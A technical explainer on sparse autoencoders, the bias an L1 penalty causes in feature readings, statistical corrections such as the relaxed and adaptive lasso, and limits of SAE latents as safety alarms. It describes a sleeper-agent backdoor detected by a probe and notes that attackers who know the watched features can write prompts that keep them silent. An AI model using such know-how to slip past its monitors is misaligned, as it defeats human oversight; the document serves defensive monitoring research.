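# Shrinkage and absorption in sparse autoencoder features, and whether such features can serve as safety monitors

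## How sparse features are read from a language model and turned into alarms

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a sum of a few directions picked from a large learned set. Researchers train SAEs because many of these directions seem to match things a person can name, such as French text, a security hole in a program, or flattery. If one of them matched deception or harmful intent, a developer could measure how strongly it is present and raise an alarm when the reading passes a threshold. Two known errors interfere with this kind of monitoring. In shrinkage, the penalty long used to train SAEs makes the readings too low. In absorption, the pressure to use few directions at once can hold a general direction at zero while a more specific one takes its place. How much either error matters depends on how the readings are computed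 and what the alarm is for.

### Directions, superposition and the autoencoder

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for every token, called the activation. Single entries of that vector rarely have a clean meaning, since one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Most attempts to monitor a model from the inside therefore assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a version in which projecting an activation onto the direction approximately measures how strongly the concept is present. It describes the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. One apparent exception is days and months, which seem to lie on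 circles in some models and so do not fit on a single line.

A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably represents more concepts than that. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on synthetic data and found that the networks represented more features than they had dimensions. They called this superposition. The feature directions overlap, which is tolerable as long as features are sparse, meaning that most of them are absent from any one input. This overlap causes interference, because a reading along one direction also picks up part of every overlapping feature that is present. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in full-size language models is still a hypothesis, because neurons can come to respond to several concepts for other reasons.

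In autumn 2023 two groups applied SAEs to this problem. Cunningham and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, sampled activations from one place in the model, trained an SAE on them, then interpreted the resulting directions with automated tools. This procedure has changed little since. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features.

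Write x for an activation with n entries, and let the dictionary hold m directions d₁, …, dₘ, with m much larger than n. In the standard design, which Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, set out as their baseline, an encoder computes m numbers, the latents:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + a)

Here E is a learned matrix, a and b are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation from the latents:

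x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b

Training minimises the following loss, averaged over a large collection of activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The squared distance measures how badly the decoder rebuilds x. The rest of the loss is the L1 penalty, weighted by λ, which is a plain sum of the latents because none of them is negative. The designer wants a small L0, the number of nonzero latents, but L0 is flat almost everywhere and jumps when a latent switches on, so gradient descent gets no usable signal from it. Designers use the L1 penalty as a stand-in because it has a slope.

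The decoder directions dᵢ also need a fixed length, because otherwise halving every latent and doubling the length of every dᵢ would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction or which latents are nonzero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore follow Bricken's group and hold every decoder direction at length one. This also gives the latents a common unit, so a latent of 3 means that the decoder adds a vector of length 3 along that direction. Without such a unit, a threshold on a latent would make little sense.

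A small example shows what an encoder does. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, put three directions of length one in a plane, at 120° to each other: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). In this example, the encoder projects x onto each direction and sets negative results to zero, with both offsets at zero.

Suppose only the first feature is present, with strength 2, so that x = (2, 0). The projections are 2, −1 and −1, the latents are 2, 0 and 0, and the reconstruction is exact. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.2, all of it from the penalty. Now add the second feature with strength 1, which gives x = (1.5, 0.87). The projections become 1.5, 0 and −1.5. The encoder gives the first feature a strength of 1.5 and misses the second, so an alarm on the second feature would not fire even though the feature is present. The squared error is 0.75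 and the loss is 0.9.

That miss comes from interference alone, not from shrinkage or absorption. A search for the nonnegative combination of directions that rebuilds x with the smallest sum of coefficients would have returned the correct 2 and 1. Classical dictionary methods run such a search for every input, but Barez and colleagues note that it does not scale to modern language models, so an SAE uses one matrix multiplication and a cutoff instead. This two-dimensional example exaggerates the problem, because directions in thousands of dimensions can overlap far less than these three do.

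Shi and colleagues distinguish a "feature", a direction that is supposed to stand for a concept in the model, from a "latent", the SAE's estimate of how strongly that feature is present. One dictionary for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million latents, of which roughly 12 million were live, but these figures do not count the model's concepts. Rajamanoharan and colleagues analyze a latent as two estimates, and a monitor depends on both. Whether the latent is above zero indicates whether the feature is present, and its size indicates how strongly.

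### From a latent to an alarm

A feature monitor raises an alarm when one latent, or a fixed combination of latents, passes a threshold. The main alternative is the linear probe, which doesn't use the dictionary. A probe computes a weighted sum of the entries of the activation vector x, with weights fitted to labelled examples of the concept and of its absence. The simplest version uses the average activation over the positive examples minus the average over the negative ones as its weights.

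Probes and SAE latents both produce a number that is compared with a threshold, but they need labels at different stages. A probe needs labelled examples to learn its direction. An SAE trains on unlabelled activations, which is its main attraction for safety work, because its dictionary may contain a candidate latent for a danger that nobody thought to label. Somebody still has to decide what the latent means, choose it from among similar ones, and set the threshold. Doing that responsibly requires examples labelled as dangerous, to check whether the latent fires, and others labelled as harmless, to measure how often it fires anyway.

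Those labels are harder to get for some targets than for others. A monitor of user requests might detect questions about making a weapon. People can label these by reading the text, and an ordinary text classifier may be able to detect them too. A monitor of the model's own state might detect an intention to deceive the user, which may leave no trace in the output. Activations could then reveal something that the text does not, but labels for this kind of target are also the easiest to get wrong. For example, a latent that responds to text about deception will fire when a novelist asks for a con man's monologue, even though the model is not deceiving anyone.

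The sleeper-agent experiment of MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), recounted by Barez and colleagues, shows one way to work around the shortage of labels. A sleeper agent is a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears in its prompt, such as the year 2024 in place of 2023, and then follows a hidden harmful policy. To build their probe, the researchers wrote pairs of short exchanges in which a human asks whether the assistant is doing something dangerous, and the assistant answers yes in one and no in the other. They used no examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. They took the difference between the average activations for the two answers as a direction, and projections onto it separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. The researchers' explanation is that activations on triggered and ordinary prompts lay so far apart that many directions would have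 separated them. A backdoor that researchers planted may well be easier to detect than a bad disposition that nobody intended.

### Counting the errors

At a given threshold, an alarm's recall is the share of dangerous cases that set it off, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that do. Lowering the threshold raises both. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers often report the AUROC, the probability that a random dangerous example scores above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The sleeper-agent probe had an AUROC above 0.99.

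A detector can have a high AUROC and still be useless as an alarm. For example, a detector that scores every dangerous exchange above 99% of the harmless ones but below the remaining 1% has an AUROC of 0.99. If the threshold is set so that only 0.1% of harmless exchanges trigger the alarm, it catches no dangerous ones. AUROC averages recall over all false-positive rates, including many that no developer would tolerate, so recall at a very low false-positive rate is a more useful measure for rare dangers.

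How low that rate must be depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that are dangerous. Suppose one exchange in 100,000 is dangerous, and a monitor has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Over 100,000 exchanges it will raise 0.9 true alarms on average. The 99,999 harmless exchanges will produce about 100 false ones. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. In general, with base rate π, recall r and false-positive rate f, the share of alarms that are true is

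πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Perfect recall would barely help here, since it would still yield only one true alarm per hundred false ones. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0009%, less than a hundredth of its earlier value. The monitor is still a good first filter for a slower and more careful check, because it cuts the number of exchanges to read from 100,000 to about 101. But suspending a customer's account because of an alarm alone would be indefensible.

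A developer can learn little from a false-positive rate without knowing whether it is per token or per exchange. An SAE produces latents for every token, so a monitor with a false-positive rate of 0.1% per token has many chances to raise a false alarm in a single exchange. If errors on separate tokens were independent, it would raise at least one in 63% of 1,000-token exchanges. Real errors cluster, so the true figure would be lower.

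Recall is hard to measure because dangerous examples are scarce. A monitor with a true miss rate of p would catch all 300 dangerous examples in a test with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which drops below 5% once p reaches about 1%. If a monitor does catch all 300, the test therefore bounds its miss rate at about 1% with 95% confidence. By the rule of three, the bound after n examples without a miss is roughly 3/n, so 30 examples would bound the miss rate at only about 10%. The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. Showing a false-positive rate of at most 0.0009% with the same confidence takes more than 330,000 harmless exchanges without an alarm.

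The rule assumes that the examples are independent and come from the same population the monitor will be used on. Three hundred rewordings of ten requests are closer to ten independent examples than to three hundred, and with ten examples the true miss rate could be as high as about 26%.

### How a feature monitor fails

A feature monitor can go wrong in four ways, and the remedies differ.

1. The strength is too low. An L1 penalty charges for magnitude, so a latent can read low even when its feature is clearly present, and the reading may stay under the threshold. If every reading were low by the same factor, a lower threshold would repair this completely, since the ranking of inputs would not change and neither would the AUROC. Trouble begins when the shortfall varies from input to input, or when someone carries a threshold over from an SAE with a different λ.

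2. The latent does not fire. No adjustment of the threshold can separate a dangerous input on which the latent is exactly zero from the mass of harmless inputs where it is also zero. Absorption causes such gaps, and so can interference. A close match between the learned direction and the true one is no protection. In synthetic tests by Bal (2026), which Shi and colleagues review, 22 features had a close match in the dictionary, yet for 2 of them the matching latent stayed silent whenever the feature was present. In a degraded dictionary the number rose as high as 17.

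3. The label is wrong. People and automated tools usually name a latent after the inputs on which it is strongest, and such names come too easily. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), in an experiment that Shi and colleagues also describe, showed annotators the top sentences for coordinates of the language model BERT and for random directions. The annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for real coordinates and in 82% of those for random directions, against 14% for sentences drawn at random. A convincing name therefore needs a test on inputs that played no part in choosing it.

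4. The threshold comes from unrepresentative data. A developer may tune an alarm on short English prompts and then meet slang, other languages, long documents and people who are trying to get past it. Barez and colleagues warn that latents may respond unreliably to such inputs, and that attackers who learn which features a developer watches can write prompts that leave them inactive. The monitor gives no error message when this happens. Its log looks just as it would on a day without danger.

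## Why an L1 penalty underestimates feature strength

An L1 penalty charges the same price for every unit of a latent, whereas the squared error hardly grows when a latent first drops below its true value. Reading a little too low therefore always lowers the loss. To see how much too low, hold the dictionary fixed and look for the latents that minimise the loss on a single activation. Statisticians call this problem the lasso and use it to pick a few relevant variables out of many. Tibshirani (2012), in *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness*, writes it as half the squared error plus λ times the L1 norm. With nonnegative latents, and with the offset b already subtracted from x, the quantity to minimise is

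½‖x − (z₁d₁ + … + zₘdₘ)‖² + λ(z₁ + … + zₘ)

A λ of 0.2 in this form corresponds to 0.4 in the SAE loss given earlier, which has no factor of ½.

### Perpendicular directions

If the directions are perpendicular and have length one, the squared error splits into a separate term for each of them. Write cᵢ for the projection of x onto dᵢ. Each latent then minimises ½(cᵢ − zᵢ)² + λzᵢ on its own. The slope of this expression is zᵢ − cᵢ + λ, which is zero at zᵢ = cᵢ − λ. If that value is negative, the best allowed latent is zero, so

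zᵢ = max(cᵢ − λ, 0)

This rule is called soft thresholding. With λ = 0.2, the reading for a feature of strength 1.0 is 0.8. That reading gives a loss of 0.18 (0.02 from error and 0.16 from the penalty), while the correct reading of 1.0 would give a loss of 0.2, all from the penalty. The reading for a feature of strength 0.15 is zero, because leaving the feature out adds about 0.01 to the loss and reading it correctly would add 0.03.

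An L0 penalty of μ per nonzero latent would keep a direction at full strength if cᵢ²/2 is above μ and set any weaker one to zero. The constant shortfall of λ comes from using the L1 norm in place of L0.

### Overlapping directions

When active directions overlap, the squared error no longer splits. At the minimum, though, a slight change in any active latent must leave the total unchanged, so the remaining error has a projection of exactly λ onto every active direction. Suppose x is an exact sum of the features in the support, with true strengths s. Collect the inner products between the active directions in a square matrix G, the Gram matrix, which has ones on its diagonal. The condition becomes G(s − z) = λ1, where 1 is a vector of ones, and solving it gives

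z = s − λG⁻¹1

This is Tibshirani's formula for the lasso solution, applied to positive latents and a noiseless activation. When the active directions are perpendicular, G⁻¹ is the identity and every latent shrinks by λ. For two active directions with inner product ρ, each latent shrinks by λ/(1 + ρ).

At λ = 0.2, a feature of strength 1.0 reads 0.8 when it is active alone. It reads 0.875 when another feature is active and their directions have an inner product of 0.6, but only 0.6 when the inner product is −0.5. Directions that point partly against each other cancel in the reconstruction, so lowering both latents together reduces the penalty with little loss of accuracy. The three directions at 120° from the earlier example have inner products of −0.5. If two of them are active with true strengths of 2 and 1, the exact solution gives 1.6 and 0.6, a shortfall of 0.4 each.

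The shortfall depends on which other features are active and on the angles between them. It doesn't depend on how strong the other features are, as long as none of their estimated strengths falls to zero.

When two latents have nearly the same direction, their combined strength is well determined, but a small disturbance can move it from one to the other. With exact ties, even which latents are active can be arbitrary. Tibshirani gives a regression with five measurements and ten variables in which two algorithms reach equally good solutions, one with a coefficient of 0.497 on the fourth variable and the other with zero. Exact ties have probability zero when the entries come from a continuous distribution, so they should be rare in a learned dictionary. Near ties can still make readings unstable. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod argue in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*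 (2026) that this instability makes the exact solution hard for a simple encoder to learn.

### How an absent feature can fire

Shrinking the features that are present can switch on a latent whose feature is absent. For example, suppose two perpendicular features are each present with strength 1, and a third feature is absent but its direction has an inner product of 0.6 with each of them. λ is still 0.2.

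If only the first two latents were active, both would read 0.8 and leave an error of 0.2d₁ + 0.2d₂. The projection of that error onto d₃ is 0.12 + 0.12 = 0.24. Raising the third latent slightly would thus reduce the error term by 0.24 per unit and add only 0.2 per unit in penalty, so the third latent switches on. With all three active, the formula above gives

z₁ = z₂ ≈ 0.71 and z₃ ≈ 0.14

The total loss falls only from 0.360 to 0.357, but that is enough to make the wrong support optimal. One unit along d₃ replaces 0.6 units along d₁ and 0.6 along d₂, which reduces the L1 norm from 1.2 to 1.

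The same test works in general, by approximating the absent direction as closely as possible with a weighted sum of the active ones and then adding up the weights. If the total is above 1, the absent latent fires. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, call the requirement that the total stay below 1 the irrepresentable condition. They proved that it is almost necessary and sufficient for the lasso to find the right variables as the amount of data grows. According to *The sparsity and bias of the Lasso selection in high-dimensional linear regression* (2008), a slightly weaker version is exactly necessary and sufficient for getting the zeros right when there is no noise.

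Changing λ does not fix the example. For small λ the false reading is about 0.71λ, which shrinks with the penalty but never reaches zero. For λ between 0.7 and 1.2, only the absent feature fires. Zhao and Yu saw the same behaviour in a simulation with 1,000 samples, where the outcome depended on two variables and a third was mostly a mixture of them. When both true coefficients were positive, the lasso selected the irrelevant third variable first and never dropped it. When one was negative, the lasso selected the correct variables at a suitable λ. They attribute the failure to over-shrinkage, since the irrelevant variable compensates for the shrinkage of the true coefficients. Later corrections such as the adaptive and relaxed lasso are therefore designed to shrink the retained coefficients less.

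"Shrinkage" is a loose name, because an L1 penalty can also make a latent too large. In the example, the third latent is 0.14 too high, so it would be 0.64 if the third feature were present with strength 0.5. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) describes the penalty as biasing every active coefficient toward zero, which holds for perpendicular directions but not in this example.

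How often this happens in a real dictionary is less clear. Chaudhry and colleagues' claim that overcomplete dictionaries for language models necessarily violate the irrepresentable condition is too strong if it means that every set of active features violates it. If 50 features are active and all directions are random in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the weights for an absent direction typically sum to about 0.11 in magnitude, so a sum above 1 would be a nine-standard-deviation event. Violations in sparse activations must therefore come mainly from families of related directions, such as several that represent kinds of dishonesty, and a safety monitor is likely to watch these same directions.

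When many features are active at once, even unrelated directions cause false firing. In *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path*, Su, Bogdan and Candès (2015) simulated 1,000 independent variables with 1,010 measurements, where 200 variables had a strong effect. Ordinary least squares ranked those 200 above all the others. As they lowered λ, the lasso selected its first false variable after finding only 32 true ones on average. By the time it had found all 200, about 15% of its selections were false, or around 35 variables. They also proved that the problem persists without any noise, because shrinkage leaves part of each signal unexplained, and that part acts as noise for the other variables. But a fifth of the variables in their simulation had an effect, and an SAE normally has a far smaller share of its latents active.

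### Consequences for an alarm

Suppose a developer wants an alarm whenever a feature's true strength exceeds 0.9. If the feature directions are perpendicular and λ = 0.2, the developer can set the latent's threshold to 0.7, because the penalty lowers every nonzero reading by the same 0.2. The AUROC can therefore change only through ties at zero. For example, a dangerous input with strength 0.15 and a harmless one with strength 0 would both read 0. Such ties make a monitor worse at catching faint signals, but they don't affect an alarm set at a true strength of 0.9, which would ignore both inputs anyway.

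Overlap between feature directions does more damage because it can change how inputs rank. A dangerous input might contain the monitored feature at strength 1.0, along with another active feature whose direction has an inner product of −0.5 with the monitored feature's direction. The latent's activation would be 0.6. A harmless input might contain the monitored feature at strength 0.75, along with a feature whose inner product is 0.6, and the activation would be 0.625. The harmless input would rank higher, so any threshold low enough to catch the dangerous input would also flag the harmless one.

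The two shortfalls differ by 0.275, so shrinkage in these contexts cannot reverse the order of two inputs whose true strengths differ by more than that. The effect on AUROC depends on how many pairs of dangerous and harmless inputs have true strengths closer than 0.275. Halving λ halves the difference between the shortfalls as long as the same latents are active, but a lighter penalty usually means more active latents per token.

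False firing creates a similar conflict at the low end. In the three-direction example, the absent feature reads 0.14. When that feature is present with strength 0.3 and is alone in its input, it reads 0.1. A threshold low enough to catch the real occurrence therefore also raises a false alarm in the case where the feature is absent.

### What changes with a trained encoder

Because an SAE's encoder replaces this minimisation with one fixed set of learned weights, its errors follow a different pattern.

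Consider a single latent that overlaps with nothing and has no offset, so that it can only multiply the true strength s by a gain g. Its average loss over the training data is

½(1 − g)² · mean(s²) + λg · mean(s)

and the best gain is

g = 1 − λ · mean(s) / mean(s²)

or zero if this is negative. Shrinkage is now proportional. If the feature appears with strengths of 1.0 and 0.15 equally often and λ = 0.2, the gain is about 0.78 and the readings are 0.78 and 0.12. The weak signal that soft thresholding would delete survives, and rescaling the threshold undoes the error completely. How often the feature appears makes no difference, because inputs without it lower both means by the same factor.

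In *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, Wright and Sharkey (2024) found that when a feature always has the same strength when present, the SAE subtracts a constant from that strength and loses any feature weaker than the constant. The formula above gives the same result, since with a single strength s the gain is 1 − λ/s and the reading is s − λ. Constant and proportional errors differ only when a feature's strength varies. Standard encoders do have an offset, and with a gain of 1 and an offset of −λ, an isolated latent reproduces soft thresholding exactly, including the loss of weak signals.

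Wright and Sharkey also describe what they call regression dilution, which lowers readings even without a penalty. Interference from other features acts as noise on the encoder's input, and the best weight for a noisy input is smaller than for a clean one. They expect this to affect rare features most, because interference makes up a larger share of what those features' latents pick up.

When several features are active, each one adds its strength times its overlap with the latent's encoder weights to the latent's reading before the cutoff. A strong neighbour therefore distorts the reading more than a weak one, whereas in the exact solution the distortion depended only on whether the neighbour was active.

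The amortisation gap is how far the encoder's latents fall short of the best possible latents for the same dictionary. "Amortised" means that an encoder, trained once, replaces a separate search on every input. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap disappears only when the encoder is flexible enough to compute the best latents for every activation and has learned to do so.

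*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that an encoder with one linear step and one cutoff cannot always recover feature strengths when there are more features than dimensions and two or more can be active in any combination. For example, three features in a plane can point 120° apart, with the first along (1, 0). To recover the first feature's strength while the second is also active, its latent needs the weights (1, 0.58), which cancel the second feature's contribution. While the third is active, it needs (1, −0.58) instead. The latent has only one set of weights, so it must get the first feature's strength wrong in at least one of these cases.

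O'Neill and colleagues then measured the gap on synthetic data with 16 features in 8 dimensions and three features active at a time. When they supplied the true dictionary, searching for the best latents on each input recovered the true strengths more accurately than the SAE's encoder did. When the SAE had to learn its dictionary, the same search using the learned dictionary did about as well as the encoder. Classical sparse coding, which also uses a search while learning the dictionary, scored over 10% higher.

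The learned directions may therefore matter more than the encoder. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, tested this by keeping a trained SAE's dictionary and replacing its encoder with an exact iterative search. Recovery of the true features barely improved, because many learned directions pointed the wrong way. With the true dictionary, the same search recovered the features almost perfectly, even when there were 10,000 of them. More training data did not help the SAEs. In a test with 100 features in 47 dimensions, the correlation between estimated and true feature strengths rose from about 0.5 to about 0.98 for classical dictionary learning once it had 1,000 samples, while the SAEs' correlation remained lower.

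Barin-Pacela and colleagues also withheld certain combinations of features during training and then tested the SAEs on them. The SAEs did worse on these combinations, since an encoder can learn to rely on features that usually occur together. This matters for a safety monitor because a dangerous request may well combine topics that rarely appear together in ordinary text.

Better inference has its own drawbacks. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports that, on Google's Gemma-2-2B model, SAEs that select latents one at a time rebuilt activations more accurately than standard designs, but they took much longer to train and their latents were worse at predicting labels. Barin-Pacela and colleagues got better results on the same model using classical dictionary learning and a search on every input. Classifiers trained on those latents averaged 95.8%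 accuracy over eight text datasets, compared with 94.6% for an SAE. None of the datasets held back known combinations of concepts, so the comparison does not show how either method would handle unfamiliar combinations.

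## How statisticians correct the bias, and what each correction assumes

An L1 penalty sets most latents to zero, as the designer intends, but it also lowers the rest, which is unwanted. Most corrections keep this selection and reduce the penalty on the latents left nonzero, so they depend on the penalty having selected the right ones.

### Refitting the selected latents

The simplest correction runs the lasso, keeps its support, throws away its strengths and fits again by ordinary least squares. If G_S is the Gram matrix of the selected directions and c_S holds the projections of x onto them, the refitted latents are

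z_S = G_S⁻¹c_S

In the three-direction example, the first two features are present with strength 1 and the third is absent, but the lasso estimates 0.71, 0.71 and 0.14. The projections of x onto the three directions are 1, 1 and 1.2, and refitting on all three gives exactly 1, 1 and 0. Wrongly including the third direction does not distort the estimates here because x is an exact sum of the first two. With random noise of standard deviation σ in every direction, the refitted value of the third latent would scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1.9σ, because its direction overlaps heavily with the other two.

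Refitting also fixes the earlier ranking error, in which a harmless input had a higher reading than a dangerous one. As long as the support includes both active features for each input, the dangerous input now reads 1.0 and the harmless one 0.75.

Meinshausen (2007) proposed a two-stage method called the relaxed lasso. The second stage solves the lasso again using only the selected variables, with a penalty of φλ for some φ between 0 and 1. Setting φ = 1 gives the original lasso, and φ = 0 gives the plain refit. In the example, φ = 0.5 gives 0.86, 0.86 and 0.07. Keeping some penalty can help when the data are noisy. *The Relaxed Lasso*, a guide to the statistics package glmnet, uses a refit with no penalty and warns of trouble when the selected variables become nearly as numerous as the measurements. For an SAE, the measurements are the entries of one activation, so 100 active latents in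 4,096 dimensions are well within the limit.

Refitting cannot restore a feature that the selection has dropped. At λ = 0.8, the lasso gives readings of 0, 0 and 0.4 in the three-direction example, so it selects only the absent feature. Refitting raises that feature's reading to 1.2 and leaves the two real features at zero. An alarm on the absent feature would then receive a stronger false signal. Zhang (2010), in *Nearly unbiased variable selection under minimax concave penalty*, likewise warns that selecting again after the lasso may not recover what the lasso missed.

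### Reweighting the penalty

Zou (2006), in *The Adaptive Lasso and Its Oracle Properties*, gave each coefficient its own penalty. The adaptive lasso starts from an initial estimate ẑ and then minimises

½‖x − (z₁d₁ + … + zₘdₘ)‖² + λ(w₁z₁ + … + wₘzₘ), with wᵢ = 1/ẑᵢ^γ

for some γ above zero. A latent with a strong initial reading pays little, and one with a weak initial reading pays a lot.

With the lasso readings as the initial estimate and γ = 1, the weights in the three-direction example are 1.4, 1.4 and 7. One unit along the third direction still replaces 0.6 units along each of the others, but this swap now lowers the weighted penalty by 1.68 and raises it by 7, so the third latent stays off. With λ = 0.04 in the second fit, the readings are 0.94, 0.94 and 0. Lowering λ further brings the first two readings as close to 1 as desired while the third stays at 0, whereas in the plain lasso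 the false third latent fires at every small λ.

The adaptive lasso needs a good initial estimate. If it started from the readings at λ = 0.8, where the two real features are at zero, their penalty weights would be infinite and they would stay at zero. Zou suggests starting from ordinary least squares, but that has no unique solution when there are more directions than dimensions.

### Three aims for a penalty

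Fan and Li (2001), in *Variable Selection via Nonconcave Penalized Likelihood and its Oracle Properties*, looked for a single penalty that would need no second fit. They wanted an estimate with three properties:

- near-unbiasedness, so that large coefficients keep their size
- sparsity, so that small ones become exactly zero
- continuity, so that a slight change in the data cannot make the estimate jump

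For one isolated direction with projection c and penalty p(z), the estimate is the z that minimises ½(c − z)² + p(z), which has slope z + p′(z) − c. The estimate is nearly unbiased if p′(z) is zero for large z. It is sparse if z + p′(z) stays above zero, and it is continuous in c only if z + p′(z) is lowest at z = 0.

For the L1 penalty, z + p′(z) equals z + λ, which is lowest at z = 0, so the estimate is sparse and continuous. But the estimate is biased because the penalty's slope stays at λ however large z is. Hard thresholding gives up continuity instead. It keeps c unchanged if c exceeds λ and otherwise returns zero, so with λ = 0.2, a projection of 0.199 gives 0 and one of 0.201 gives 0.201. For Fan and Li's hard-thresholding penalty, z + p′(z) falls from 2λ at z = 0 to λ at z = λ, so the estimate skips all values between 0 and λ. Any alarm threshold between 0 and 0.2 would behave like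 a threshold of 0.2, and a little noise could switch the latent between zero and a value above that threshold.

Fan and Li's own proposal, SCAD (smoothly clipped absolute deviation), has the same slope as L1 up to λ and then lets it fall to zero:

p′(z) = λ for z ≤ λ, (kλ − z)/(k − 1) for λ < z ≤ kλ, and 0 beyond

Fan and Li recommend k = 3.7 for SCAD. The slope of Zhang's minimax concave penalty (MCP) falls from z = 0 onward, with p′(z) = λ − z/k up to z = kλ and 0 beyond. The table gives each method's reading for an isolated feature, with every cutoff set to 0.2, k = 3.7 for SCAD and MCP, and γ = 1 for the adaptive lasso.

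| True strength | L1 | Hard threshold or refit | Adaptive lasso | SCAD | MCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

None of them recovers the feature of strength 0.15.

SCAD and MCP curve downwards, so the total loss can have several local minima, and a search may stop at a poor one. Zhang's remedy is to keep the penalty's curvature (at most 1/k for MCP) below the smallest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix for every small set of directions. In the three-direction example that eigenvalue is 0.15, so k must exceed 6.6. At λ = 0.2 the bias then disappears only above a strength of 1.3, so both real features, which have strength 1, are still biased. When directions are closely related, lowering k to remove the bias can therefore make the search harder.

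The gain can still be large. Zhang simulated 300 measurements of 200 variables, many of them strongly correlated, and counted how often each method selected exactly the right set. When 10 of the variables had real effects, and with a standard penalty, MCP succeeded in 77 of 100 runs, SCAD in 71 and the lasso in 45. When 40 had real effects, MCP succeeded in 81 runs, SCAD in 27 and the lasso in none.

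When noise is high, though, shrinkage can help. Fan and Li simulated 40 measurements of eight variables, three of which mattered. At a noise level of 3, the lasso's median error was 63% of that of least squares, and SCAD's was 69% to 73%, depending on how they chose k. At a noise level of 1, the lasso's error was still 63%, while SCAD's fell to between 47% and 55%.

### The oracle property

Fan and Li compared their estimator with an imaginary "oracle" that knows in advance which coefficients are zero. An estimator has the oracle property if, as the number of measurements N grows, the probability that it selects exactly the right variables approaches 1 and its estimates of their coefficients become as accurate as the oracle's.

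For SCAD they proved this assuming a fixed number of coefficients, independent observations, and a λ that goes to zero more slowly than 1/√N. The theorem concerns one local optimum and doesn't guarantee that an algorithm will find it. The lasso can't satisfy these conditions, because its bias is proportional to λ, so λ would have to fall at least as fast as 1/√N. Zou proved the property for the adaptive lasso, assuming linearly independent variables. Zhang's selection result for MCP allows more variables than measurements, but it requires small sets of variables to be far from collinear and every true nonzero coefficient to be large enough, roughly above kλ.

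The oracle property guarantees little about weak signals. Fan and Li relate it to an example by Hodges, in which a statistician averages N measurements with noise of standard deviation 1 and replaces the average with zero if it is below N^(−1/4). With 10,000 measurements, the cutoff is 0.1 and the standard error is 0.01. A true mean of 0.05 is five standard errors from zero, yet the estimate will almost always be zero. For any fixed mean, this problem disappears as N grows because the cutoff keeps falling, but at any given N the estimator still deletes some clear signals.

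### Debiasing and confidence intervals

The debiased lasso can bring back dropped features. *On asymptotically optimal confidence regions and tests for high-dimensional models* (2014) derives it by inverting the conditions that hold at the lasso's minimum. Write r for the projections of the remaining error onto all m directions, and M for an approximate inverse of the full Gram matrix G. The corrected estimate is

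b = z + Mr

In the three-direction example, G has an exact inverse and every entry of r is 0.2, so the correction gives 1, 1 and 0. Starting from the bad solution at λ = 0.8 gives the same answer, because the remaining error contains the features that the lasso dropped. The correction would also restore an isolated feature of strength 0.15.

Nearly every entry of b is nonzero, so the estimate is no longer sparse. But each entry has a confidence interval, so a monitor could raise an alarm only when the lower end of the interval is above the threshold. If the noise in the example has a standard deviation of 0.1, the 95% interval for the third feature is its estimate plus or minus 0.37, so an estimate of 0.3 would be compatible with the feature being absent.

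When there are more directions than dimensions, G has no inverse, so M can only approximate one. The usual guarantee then requires the number of active features to be small compared with √n / log m. For an activation with 4,096 entries and a dictionary of 131,072 directions, that ratio is about 5. The guarantee is asymptotic, so 5 isn't a strict limit, but SAEs often have 30 to 130 latents active on a token, well above that.

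### The adaptive elastic net SAE

The elastic net deals with near-duplicate directions, which make the lasso unstable. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, added a squared penalty λ₂(z₁² + … + zₘ²) to the L1 penalty. Strongly correlated variables then tend to enter or leave the support together. For example, if two latents share a direction present at strength 1, each activates at 0.36 when λ = 0.2 and λ₂ = 0.1. The result is stable, but an alarm on one latent detects only slightly more than a third of the direction's strength.

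The squared penalty also adds shrinkage and can make false firing worse. In the three-direction example, the same settings give readings of 0.50, 0.50 and 0.33, so the absent feature's reading more than doubles. Statisticians therefore combine the squared penalty with adaptive weights, and Chaudhry and colleagues applied this combination to SAEs.

A separate initial fit for every token would take too much compute, so the method uses a running average of each latent over the training data. A latent's weight is the square root of a reference average divided by its own, limited to between 0.01 and 10. The reference is the mean over the most active 5% of latents. For the first 4,000 training steps every weight is 1, so that latents that start poorly by chance have time to develop.

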